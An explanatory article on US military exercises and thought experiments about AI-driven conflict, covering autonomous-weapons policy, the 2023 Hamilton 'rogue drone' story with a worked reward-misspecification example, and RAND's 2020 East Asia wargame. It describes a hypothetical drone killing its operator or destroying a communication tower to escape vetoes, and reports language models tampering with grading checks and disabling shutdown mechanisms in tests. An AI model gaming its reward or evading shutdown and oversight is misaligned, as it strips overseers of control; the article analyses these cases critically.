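# US Military Exercises That Imagine AI-Driven Conflict or Errant Autonomous Systems

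## What military exercises are and how reports of them arise

The US armed forces, and the research institutes that work with them, often work through hypothetical crises. In recent years, some of these have involved artificial intelligence (AI), such as a drone that turns on its operator, unmanned forces that worsen a standoff in East Asia, or software agents that attack computer networks on their own. Journalists then report that the US military has "imagined" or "simulated" an AI starting a war. The event behind such a report may be one officer speculating at a conference, a wargame played over several days between teams of officials, or a trial with a real aircraft.

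The Department of Defense is responsible for many of these exercises. Under an executive order of 5 September 2025, it also uses the name Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this name as a "secondary designation".

### Five ways to study a crisis that has not happened

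An officer might worry, for example, that a patrol drone with target-recognition software could mistake a foreign survey plane for an attacking aircraft and shoot it down. The officer could study this risk in roughly five ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave undecided in advance.

A thought experiment takes the fewest resources. The officer reasons about the case alone or with a colleague and decides every part of it, including what the designers told the drone to do, what it misidentified, and how the story ends. The officer doesn't check the scenario against players, software or tests, so the result is at most an argument that something could happen, or a question for engineers to investigate.

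A written scenario takes more people and more detail. Writers, often working with specialists from industry and the military services, set out the date, place, equipment and sequence of events. In threatcasting, a workshop method, groups write stories of future threats and then work backward to steps that could prevent them. The writers still decide how the story ends. But in working out the details, they have to consider questions they could overlook in a loose idea, such as who would learn of the shootdown first and whether that person could ground the other drones. The detail also makes the story more persuasive, which is a hazard because a vivid story can seem more probable than a vague one without being so.

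In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle the crisis, or people standing in for them, sit in a room and talk through what they would do. A facilitator describes the opening situation (the plane is down, 30 people are dead, the other government has gone on television) and then hands out injects, which are new pieces of invented information. The organizers usually write the injects in advance, so they arrive largely regardless of what the players say. The AI's behavior is also scripted, so the exercise cannot show whether a real system would behave that way. A tabletop is good at finding practical gaps. For example, two agencies may each have assumed that the other would call the foreign ministry, or nobody may be able to say who has the authority to switch the drones off. The organizers then write an after-action report.

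A wargame adds an opponent. Teams play the two countries, and each decides its moves without seeing the other's. Umpires then work out the combined result using rules, dice, a computer model or their own judgment, and tell each team what it would be able to see before the next turn begins. The designers set the map, the forces and what the machines can do, but the players' decisions can still surprise them. The team that lost the survey plane may do nothing, or it may sink a ship. The players' explanations of their decisions are often the most useful result. Since a game with busy officials is hard to repeat, organizers commonly have results from only one or a few runs.

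Computer simulations and live trials test the most. In a simulation, analysts write the behavior of both sides into software and run it many times with varied settings. They can then count, for example, how many runs out of a thousand end with a drone firing wrongly, but the count is only as good as the rules they wrote. In a live trial, a crew flies the actual drone with its actual software over a test range, against targets the testers have chosen and with some means of stopping it. Only a live trial gives the machine itself a chance to do something nobody wrote down beforehand. Some recent work falls between these kinds, such as wargames in which researchers use language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, as players. People also use the terms loosely, so a reporter who hears the word "simulation" may have been told about any of the five kinds.

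### Exercises, war plans and forecasts

A war plan sets out what each force would do, and a commander keeps it ready to carry out. An exercise can test such a plan, but its script does not commit anyone to action. Playing through a war that begins with a faulty drone does not mean that officials have a plan for such a war, let alone that they want one.

Organizers write into the script that the drone has fired because they want to see what happens next, not because they are forecasting how probable that is. If the drone behaved properly, the players would have nothing to decide. A large number of exercises with misbehaving AI is therefore evidence that planners find the subject worth their time, but it provides very little evidence about how often AI would misbehave.

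Planners have decent reasons to study events they think unlikely. Some would do so much damage that even a small chance of them justifies a few days of preparation. Much of the work is also the same whatever the cause. An agency that has practiced restoring a network after an attack by rogue software has also practiced for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

### Who runs them, and how word gets out

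When the military runs an exercise itself, the players may hold the jobs that the scenario tests, the designers can use classified information, and the full results often aren't released. Research institutes such as RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, invite serving or former officials to play and often publish what they learned, usually without saying who said what. University researchers can run something closer to an experiment by giving many groups the same crisis, changing one feature of it, and comparing the results. The Pentagon may have had no part in such a study, even when the players are officers and the press describes it as a military wargame.

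These differences affect what the public can check. A published report from an institute or a university normally gives the scenario, the number of players and the rules, so a reader can see which events the designers wrote and which the players chose. The office that issues an official press release decides what to include, and the release tends to give more detail about who attended than about what went wrong. Leaked documents can be more candid, but a slide may leak without the page that explains it. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses or stalls, but the process is slow, and the agency may black out whatever it can lawfully withhold.

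Conference remarks are the hardest reports to check because there may be no document behind them. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told an audience in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its own operator. The scenario was a thought experiment, but it spread around the world as a test result. Stratton and Kehrt recounted in the news outlet The War Horse that the Air Force soon denied ever running such a simulation and that Hamilton corrected himself, saying, "We've never run that experiment."

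### Two kinds of escalation, and two ways a human can be present

If the invented drone shoots down the survey plane and the other country retaliates, the result is accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows because of an act that no one in authority intended. In inadvertent escalation, someone intends the act but not the escalation. For example, a commander might bomb a radar station to protect his aircraft, unaware that the other side also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack, and so make the other government fear for its nuclear forces. AI could contribute to the first kind by malfunctioning, and to the second by recommending the radar station, which is a sensible target in a narrow sense. Headlines about AI "starting a war" rarely distinguish between the two, though they need different remedies. Better testing might fix the drone, but it would do little for a commander who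 has misread his opponent.

The usual reply to both worries is that a person will stay in charge, but that can mean different things. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot act until a person approves. The Congressional Research Service equates this with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A human "on the loop" can watch the weapon and halt it, while a human "out of the loop" plays no further role once the weapon is active.

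One machine can fit more than one of these descriptions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. A weapon's category depends as much on the procedure the military chooses as on the engineering.

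A human in the loop also helps only if that person checks the machine's output. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept that output without enough checking, as when an officer approves forty computer-generated targets in an hour but looks at the images for only three. In a related and deadly failure in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington research institute, notes that humans were in the loop both times, but that automation contributed to their not understanding how the system worked. That is not quite the same as trusting a machine too much, but it is hard to see how an operator could properly check a system he does not understand.

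### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued on 21 November 2012. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, the system can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The 2012 version aimed to limit failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", according to passages the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The causes listed range from human error and coding mistakes to lost communications and enemy cyberattacks. The department revised the directive in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news item, attributed the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and reported that the core of the directive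 was unchanged.

The core requirement of US policy is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On the Congressional Research Service's reading, a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate autonomously, without anyone steering it or being in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

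The "appropriate" level of judgment has no formal definition, and the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This flexibility leaves some borderline cases unclear. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not clearly settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

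Pentagon spokespeople describe the policy more strictly than this. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true of current practice, and Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the official's statement is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's reading of what the directive requires.

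The directive's status is less clear than it was a year ago. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January memo on AI had "apparently" removed the human judgment requirement, but in late June Bloomberg News described the requirement as still in force. By then President Trump had signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, which fell in early September, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the rule.

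Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July 2026 House bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defense. Because of the "or", oversight alone would seem to be enough. Another clause addresses automation bias more directly by requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI.

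### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Bloomberg's report of 25 June 2026, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covered a different document, the joint doctrine on how US forces choose what to strike. The Pentagon had approved a revision in April without announcing it. The revision is unclassified but has not been released, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. The sentence that drew the most attention, also in that chapter, was that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

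The document says only that US forces "may" one day need full autonomy. Doctrine is general guidance, and such a statement does not authorize anyone to field a weapon. As quoted by Bloomberg, the document also warns commanders against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps them responsible for compliance with the law of war. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Still, the document was approved guidance on the subject that the exercises explore, rather than a thought experiment or workshop story.

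The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, confirmed that the new chapter exists. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision drew on lessons from "exercises, wargames, and a forward-looking assessment of the future security environment". The spokesperson did not say which wargames these were or what happened in them.

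## The Air Force drone that was said to have killed its operator (2023)

Colonel Tucker Hamilton told the best-known American story about an errant military AI, in which a drone killed its operator, as though the Air Force had run it in simulation. The story did not come from an exercise, and he withdrew the claim within ten days. The problem he was trying to illustrate is real, though, and simple arithmetic can show it.

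### How a thought experiment became a reported test

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body for aviation, held its Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Just under 70 speakers addressed more than 200 delegates. Hamilton oversaw AI tests for the Air Force and commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a center for testing drones and autonomous flight. He had also worked on a system that takes control of an F-16 from its pilot to avoid crashing into the ground. His experience gave an audience good reason to believe him if he described a simulation.

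Robinson and Bridgewater, the Society's two magazine editors, covered the talk in a few paragraphs near the end of their long write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The section's heading was "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. In their account, a drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, with a human making the final go or no-go decision. They quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." The drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. Hamilton said the drone "killed the operator" because the operator stood between it and its goal. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried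 the operator's orders.

Hamilton's quoted words are in the past tense, with "we" as the subject, and include the phrase "in simulation". He did not dispute the quotation when he corrected himself, so the error was probably in his talk and the two editors repeated it. The next paragraph of their write-up describes another American officer's project to write short stories about future warfare, which the officer presented openly as fiction.

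The press picked up Hamilton's story on Thursday 1 June. The Guardian (2023) began its report with "In a virtual test staged by the US military". The Daily Beast's headline, *U.S. Air Force's AI-Controlled Drone Test Goes Wildly Off the Rails*, left out the word "simulated", although the article included it. Vice repeatedly updated *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, with time-stamped notes at the foot of the article. At 8:37 that evening, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual person had died. At 12:55 the next morning, they revised the story again because the Air Force had denied running the simulation. At 7:30 they added that Hamilton now said he had misspoken.

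Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had "not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", a statement also quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). On 2 June the Society added a notice to its page saying that Hamilton had described a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The notice also quoted Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

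Stefanek said Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context", whereas Hamilton admitted he had made a mistake. Hamilton's explanation fits the evidence better, because it is hard to think of a context in which "We were training it in simulation" would describe a hypothetical.

There could have been a simulation after all. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* pointed out that a Pentagon press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), by the British fact-checker Full Fact, likewise could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run. But Hamilton was well placed to know about AI tests at Eglin, and he said there had been none of this kind. His denial calls for some caution because he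 had an obvious motive to make the story go away, though Full Fact found no evidence that the events had happened as he first described them.

Full Fact also could not find out who had devised the thought experiment, or where. Vice compared it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 example of a powerful AI that is instructed only to make paperclips and removes anyone who gets in the way.

### Why removing the operator would raise the score

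The drone in the story learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score (the "reward") and gradually shifts toward the actions that scored well. This training produces a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

At first the software's choices are close to random. If the simulator includes the operator's post as an object that a missile can destroy, the drone will hit it by chance in some runs. If the vetoes then stop and the drone goes on to destroy more missile sites than usual, those runs end with high scores, and training makes the same moves more likely in later runs. After enough runs, the drone may attack the operator routinely. This can happen without the software knowing what an operator is or resenting one. Hamilton's phrase about the system "realising" that the human was in the way is therefore misleading, even for a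 hypothetical.

In an invented example, a mission has 10 missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator vetoes strikes on 3 of them. The drone scores 7 if it obeys, but 10 if it silences the operator before the vetoes arrive and treats silence as permission to strike. Training will favor any way of recovering those 3 points that loses the drone fewer than 3 points elsewhere.

The trainers then add a penalty of P points for killing the operator. A drone that kills the operator now scores 10 − P, which is worse than obeying only if P is greater than 3.

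| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the 3 vetoes | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty set | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A penalty of 5 protects the operator in this mission, but the trainers have set no penalty for destroying the tower, so a drone that destroys it still earns 10. They could penalize that too, but the drone might then learn to fly behind a ridge that blocks the radio signal. Each new penalty covers only one way of gaining the 3 points, so a drone that finds another way can still gain them.

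The penalty can also be too small. If the operator vetoes 6 of the 10 sites, obeying earns only 4 points, while killing the operator and striking all 10 earns 5 after a 5-point penalty. A drone that can predict many vetoes would again do better by attacking the operator. So the penalty fails on the missions where the operator objects most, which are presumably those where a human check matters most.

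Researchers call this a misspecified reward, meaning the score measures something other than what the designers want. In this case, the designers want the drone to destroy only the sites a person has approved, but the score counts every site destroyed.

Changing the score can help, though the obvious changes have side effects. A reader's comment on *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, suggested giving the drone more points for obeying an order to hold fire than for destroying a site. At 2 points per obeyed veto, the obedient drone would score 7 + 6 = 13 and would have no reason to attack anyone. But it would now gain points from vetoes, so it might learn to propose targets the operator is bound to refuse, such as a hospital. A better fix is to count only the sites the operator has approved, so that a drone that kills the operator at the start scores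 0. The drone would still gain from anything that produces more approvals, including misleading the operator about what is at a site.

### What would have to be true of a real weapon

Hamilton's story makes sense only if the drone may fire unless someone objects, which is closer to having a human on the loop. But Robinson and Bridgewater described a human who gives the final go or no-go, which sounds like a human in the loop. Under that arrangement, a dead operator could not approve anything, so killing the operator would end the drone's scoring.

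The story also requires a strange kind of veto that stops the drone from firing at a missile site but not at its own side. If nothing in the drone enforced the veto, it could ignore the order and bomb the site, with no need to kill its operator. The War Zone similarly asked whether a system that needed human approval for lethal strikes had somehow been allowed to rewrite its own limits. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright, for example by making the weapons unusable in certain areas.

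The Air Force was experimenting with software that flies aircraft, though it is not clear how much of that software was a learned policy and how much was written by hand. In December 2022, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that AI had controlled an F-16. Air Force Times described the next step, Project Venom, in which the service planned to load autonomous software into six F-16s. Human pilots would take off and fly to the test area before the software took over. The crash-avoidance system that Hamilton had worked on was already in service and did overrule pilots, but it does so by comparing the aircraft's path with terrain data, not by maximizing a score.

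Engineers also normally stop training a policy before they put it into service. A drone in the field would not learn to attack a tower in response to a new penalty, as Hamilton's seemed to do. It would attack the tower only if it had learned to do so during training and testers had missed it.

The drone must also be able to reach the operator. The controller of a drone that attacks missile sites abroad may sit in a ground station far beyond the range of its weapons. But the Air Force also wants to fly drone "wingmen", some armed with missiles, alongside crewed fighters, and a pilot controlling one from a nearby aircraft would be well within range.

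In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, describes a standard defense against this sort of failure. Aircraft designers add a second computer, programmed in the old-fashioned way, that can "pull the plug" when the first one does something strange. Unlike a penalty, this does not depend on reducing the reward for bad behavior, but the second program must recognize the behavior as strange. That is easy when a missile is aimed at the operator and harder when a turn happens to put a ridge in the way of the radio signal.

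There is no public evidence that any fielded American weapon met all these conditions in 2023, and even after that, Just Security knew of no fully autonomous offensive US weapon.

### The critics and the documented cases

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think the episode could have happened the way Hamilton described it (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, 2023). He added that the review required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". Fear of Landing summarized an article by a writer for the technology news site TechCrunch who struggled to believe that the military would train a drone with such a crude scoring system. A BBC reporter spent a morning calling experts in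 defense and AI and found all of them "very sceptical".

Shanahan's argument is strong against the claim that such a drone could reach a combat unit, but weaker against the claim that a simulation could produce the result. A bad scoring rule can be written into a simulator quickly and easily, and a review of weapons before their development and fielding would not necessarily prevent that. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that one of her first thoughts was that this is why people test in simulation.

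Paul Scharre of CNAS was also skeptical. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning systems often do surprising things, but rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on a controller. More often, they follow directions literally or find a way to exploit the reward. He described a program that learned to play Tetris, a game in which falling blocks pile up until the player loses. It was not very good at stacking the blocks, but it learned to pause the game before the last one fell, so it never lost. The flaw is the same as in Hamilton's story about the tower. The designers wanted good play, but the scoring punished losing without penalizing pausing.

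A milder example comes from a real Air Force aircraft. *I'm flying off the wing of something that's making its own decisions*, a short item quoting The New York Times, describes an early test in which a Valkyrie drone went into a series of rolls. A major at first thought something was wrong, but the software had found that continuous rolling gave the drone's infrared sensors a clearer picture. The people watching did not expect this method, though it was not cheating, since a clearer picture was presumably useful.

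Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, told Stratton and Kehrt that an AI in a setting it was not trained for "might do completely unintended things", and that testing a system in every relevant environment is very difficult. His point is a better argument for Hamilton's caution than the drone story, because it holds even if the designer made no elementary mistake.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had helped to rewrite the autonomous weapons directive, said in a statement to DefenseScoop that the thought experiment was an example of the department taking safety seriously, and that it should increase confidence in the department's ability to develop AI responsibly. That is generous, given that the Society's notice said the thought experiment came from outside the military. An officer repeating it at a conference shows that he had considered the problem, but is little evidence of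 how well his service tests for it.

Evidence for the underlying problem has grown since 2023, much of it from language models. In tests in 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers caught models tampering with the checks that graded their work instead of doing the work. In some staged setups, models also disabled a mechanism meant to shut them down before they had finished a task, much as the drone in the story destroyed the communication tower. Testers had often designed these situations to tempt the model, and results could change a lot with the wording of the instructions. In 2026 there were also real incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits. The tests make the problem harder to dismiss as science fiction, but they do not show how a drone with separate safety hardware would behave.

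### What was true, and how far the correction traveled

Hamilton did tell the story and hold the post that the headlines gave him, and the Air Force was preparing to put autonomous software into F-16s. A badly designed score can also reward a system for getting around its operator. But Hamilton and the Air Force both said that the service had not trained such a drone and that no such drone had killed anyone, in simulation or in reality.

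Vice corrected its story quickly, with less than eleven hours between its first listed update and its last. Shanahan acknowledged that several retractions had come out very quickly, but he thought the damage was done. He said people who already distrusted the military moved on to the view that it could have happened.

Some outlets also corrected the story rather grudgingly. The Daily Beast ran a separate story, *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone DIDN'T Try to Kill Anyone*, whose headline could reasonably lead readers to think that a simulated drone had existed. The War Zone rewrote its headline, but the page's web address still contains the words "went full terminator in air force test". The news site Insider corrected its report, and South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator in simulation* carried the corrected version. The original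 version remained online in a Reader Supported News repost, *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator in a US Military Simulation*. Copies of the Society's original write-up are also still online without the notice.

The correction took longer on social media. On 2 June, the day of the Society's notice, someone posted an Instagram video in which a man presented the simulation as real. Three days later, the fact-checker Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, after Meta's system for spotting misinformation had flagged the post.

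Shanahan wanted the Air Force to put Hamilton in a room with 20 defense reporters and let him explain how the military tests AI. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, a spokesperson replied that the service had "quickly clarified" his statement and would look for opportunities to share more when information became available.

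## RAND's 2020 wargame on autonomous forces in an East Asian crisis

RAND published the results of an actual wargame about autonomous forces three years before Hamilton described his thought experiment about a drone. The game began with a standoff between China and the United States and its allies, and it ended soon after a missile attack on American and Japanese warships. RAND attributed some of the escalation to the speed of the machines. The players' moves support that explanation less than a reader might expect, but they do suggest that people react very differently to losing a machine than to losing a crew.

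### The scenario and the forces

Yuna Wong, who led the study, described the setup in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had autonomous systems and AI. Her team wanted to know, "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" They had also speculated that robots might destroy only each other, without anyone caring or even noticing.

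Wong and eight colleagues reported the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something because the losses or risks would be too great. In its public summary, RAND calls the work exploratory and refers to "a wargame", in the singular. The summary does not identify a sponsor, the players or the year in which the scenario is set. The players' backgrounds could matter, since an officer who has commanded ships may react to a lost drone differently from an analyst.

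The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private foundation in Tokyo, published an article in December 2020 that uses the report to retell the game move by move. In this account, the American and Japanese side had warships with missile defenses that could run fully autonomously, as well as unmanned aircraft for hunting submarines. Some Japanese cargo ships were also unmanned. China had drones that flew from ships, and a central AI system called Laoshi that helped its commanders make decisions. But China had been slow to modernize, so its forces at sea were still mostly crewed vessels.

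### From a declaration to a missile attack

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because China had done little to modernize its carriers.

The United States and Japan then held a large joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, while China simply watched. The two allies set the missile defenses on their warships to be fully autonomous. According to RAND's summary, players chose different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment.

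China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, as its AI directed. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, in which its submarines would attack merchant ships as well as warships. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank as a result.

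The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The two allies then decided that China's behavior was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. Wong recalled that these deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterward.

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets around the Senkakus. The defenses did not stop every missile, and the fleets suffered some damage and casualties. They withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

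### What the players decided and what the designers built in

RAND's summary states that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". Wong said in her interview that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. But it is hard to find the step in the foundation's account where this happened.

A blockade by one destroyer is slow, the Americans and Japanese considered China's behavior before they sank the submarine, and China's missile attack was retaliation for that sinking. Chinese machines are more likely to have acted before anyone could stop them when the cargo ship was lost and the unmanned aircraft was downed, but the account does not say how quickly either event happened or whether the Chinese side wanted it.

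The foundation's article emphasizes two other causes more. The American side could not work out what China's AI was trying to achieve with the blockade, so it could not tell whether China was showing restraint or preparing something worse. China may also have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. Both could happen in a crisis lasting several weeks.

Machine speed would be difficult to test in a game of this kind. Human players need time to talk and choose their moves, so they cannot play out an exchange that lasts a few seconds in real time, and the umpires have to decide what the machines did. If the rules have two autonomous systems open fire before a person can intervene, the result illustrates the designers' theory but is weak evidence for it.

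The designers also chose the starting situation, including China's dominance, the wide use of AI and the forces available to each side. The more interesting decisions came from the players, who used autonomous settings as a signal, chose to kill a submarine crew after losing unmanned aircraft, and reacted much more strongly once people had died.

The blockade is harder to classify. A person or a written rule presumably played the part of China's AI, so the strange order to the destroyer would reflect what somebody thought an AI might recommend. The Americans' confusion may still have been genuine, and it is some evidence of how people respond to a move they cannot interpret.

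### Where people decide and where they are present

RAND analyzed the game by separating two questions that discussions of "autonomous warfare" often combine: whether people or machines make most of the decisions, and whether people or machines make up most of the forces on the battlefield.

According to the foundation's article, RAND was least worried about escalation when people make the decisions and machines are present, because people can stop to reconsider and a destroyed drone creates less pressure for revenge than a dead crew. RAND considered escalation extremely likely when machines make the decisions and people are present, because the machines may do something unforeseen before anyone can intervene, and people may die as a result.

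The same reasoning applies, though less firmly, to the other two combinations. If people decide and people are also present, as in most wars so far, leaders have time to think but their mistakes can kill. If machines decide and only machines are present, a clash could grow quickly, but it would destroy only equipment until one of the machines hit a crewed ship or a city. Wong's team had imagined something like this when they speculated about robots fighting unnoticed.

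In the game, the United States and Japan relied mostly on human decisions and unmanned forces, while China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had more people at risk. This contrast fits RAND's explanation of the escalation, but because the two sides differed in both respects, the game cannot show which difference mattered. Their aims also differed. China began by announcing that it would impose its will on the region, and it might have escalated even if cautious humans had made all its decisions.

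The more cautious arrangement also had a drawback. The foundation's article concludes that the United States and Japan took a less escalatory approach but became passive, while China decided when to escalate. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to keep control, because commanders who believed that faster machines would give their side the initiative would have a reason to delegate more decisions to them, even if they understood the danger.

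### How machine speed could cause escalation

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) applied the argument about speed, which does not depend on the wargame, to a confrontation between the United States and Russia. Laird was one of Wong's coauthors, but his essay argues about what could happen and reports no further results from the wargame.

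One of his concerns is that fighting could move faster than political decisions. Suppose each side's weapons return fire within ten seconds, while leaders need 20 minutes to learn about the first shot, confer and send an order. The machines could trade as many as 120 shots before the order arrived. By then, leaders on both sides who would have accepted the loss of one drone might be dealing with a sea battle.

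Speed can also lead a government to strike first if it expects a sudden, devastating attack, because waiting could leave it too weak to respond. Laird thinks the fear of losing at machine speed could also push a country to escalate during a war, possibly to nuclear use.

He also argues that autonomous weapons could misread signals. One side might slow its attacks to show restraint or make room for diplomacy, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat this as weakness and attack harder. They could also mistake a show of resolve for preparation for an imminent attack. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023), published in a US military journal, raised a similar concern.

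Laird thinks the danger that should perhaps concern policymakers most comes more from the choice of targets than from speed. Russia could see American autonomous weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces. In his hypothetical war around 2030, NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, as an ordinary part of fighting an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, as with the bombed radar station in the earlier example of inadvertent escalation, so Moscow may feel pressure to use those forces while it can. People could cause the same misunderstanding with conventional bombers, although swarms might make such an attack more effective.

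Fast weapons differ in the risk they create. The foundation's article, drawing on the RAND report, separates software-only systems from machines that move, and systems that act at machine speed from those slow enough to work with people. Cyber defenses and the devices that protect vehicles from rockets have to react very quickly, since waiting for a person could defeat their purpose. Planning software and weapons that circle while they search for targets generally leave people more time.

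The article rates faster systems as riskier in general, with exceptions. A ship's missile defense is fast, but when it works properly it destroys only the incoming missile. The danger is that it could misidentify a target and, for instance, shoot down a civilian airliner. Laoshi was one of the slower systems because it supported human decisions. Yet if Laoshi was the AI that ordered the one-ship blockade, as seems likely, a supposedly safer kind of system caused some of the worst confusion in the game.

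Governments can also choose not to run autonomous systems at their fastest settings. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island, but that American leaders would probably limit their use during a blockade because of the risk of escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a nuclear power confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to adopt AI that makes escalation at machine speed more likely, while one that doubts its ability to retaliate may take more risks.

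These predictions are reasonable, but the players' behavior in the RAND game gives some reason to doubt that governments will hold back. The American and Japanese side turned on fully autonomous missile defense before any shooting started, partly because doing so made it look determined.

### Whether unmanned forces deter

One finding in RAND's summary is that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones. American troops stationed in an allied country deter attacks partly because the American public would probably demand a response if they were killed. A robot in the same place may fight just as well, but destroying it would create less public pressure to respond.

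RAND also reports that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones may not look like a reduced commitment to an ally, which appears to conflict with the previous finding. Both could be true, because deterring an enemy is different from reassuring an ally. Japan might see a new squadron of American drones as evidence that the United States still intends to defend it, while China concludes that it can safely shoot down a few of them. The effect would also depend on whether the drones replaced crewed aircraft or joined them.

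Players used autonomous settings to show resolve, but such a signal works only if the other side can see it, just as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen. China could watch warships gather around the Senkakus, but it would learn of a software setting aboard them only if someone announced it or its spies found out. Even then, China would have to believe that the Americans had not secretly switched the system back.

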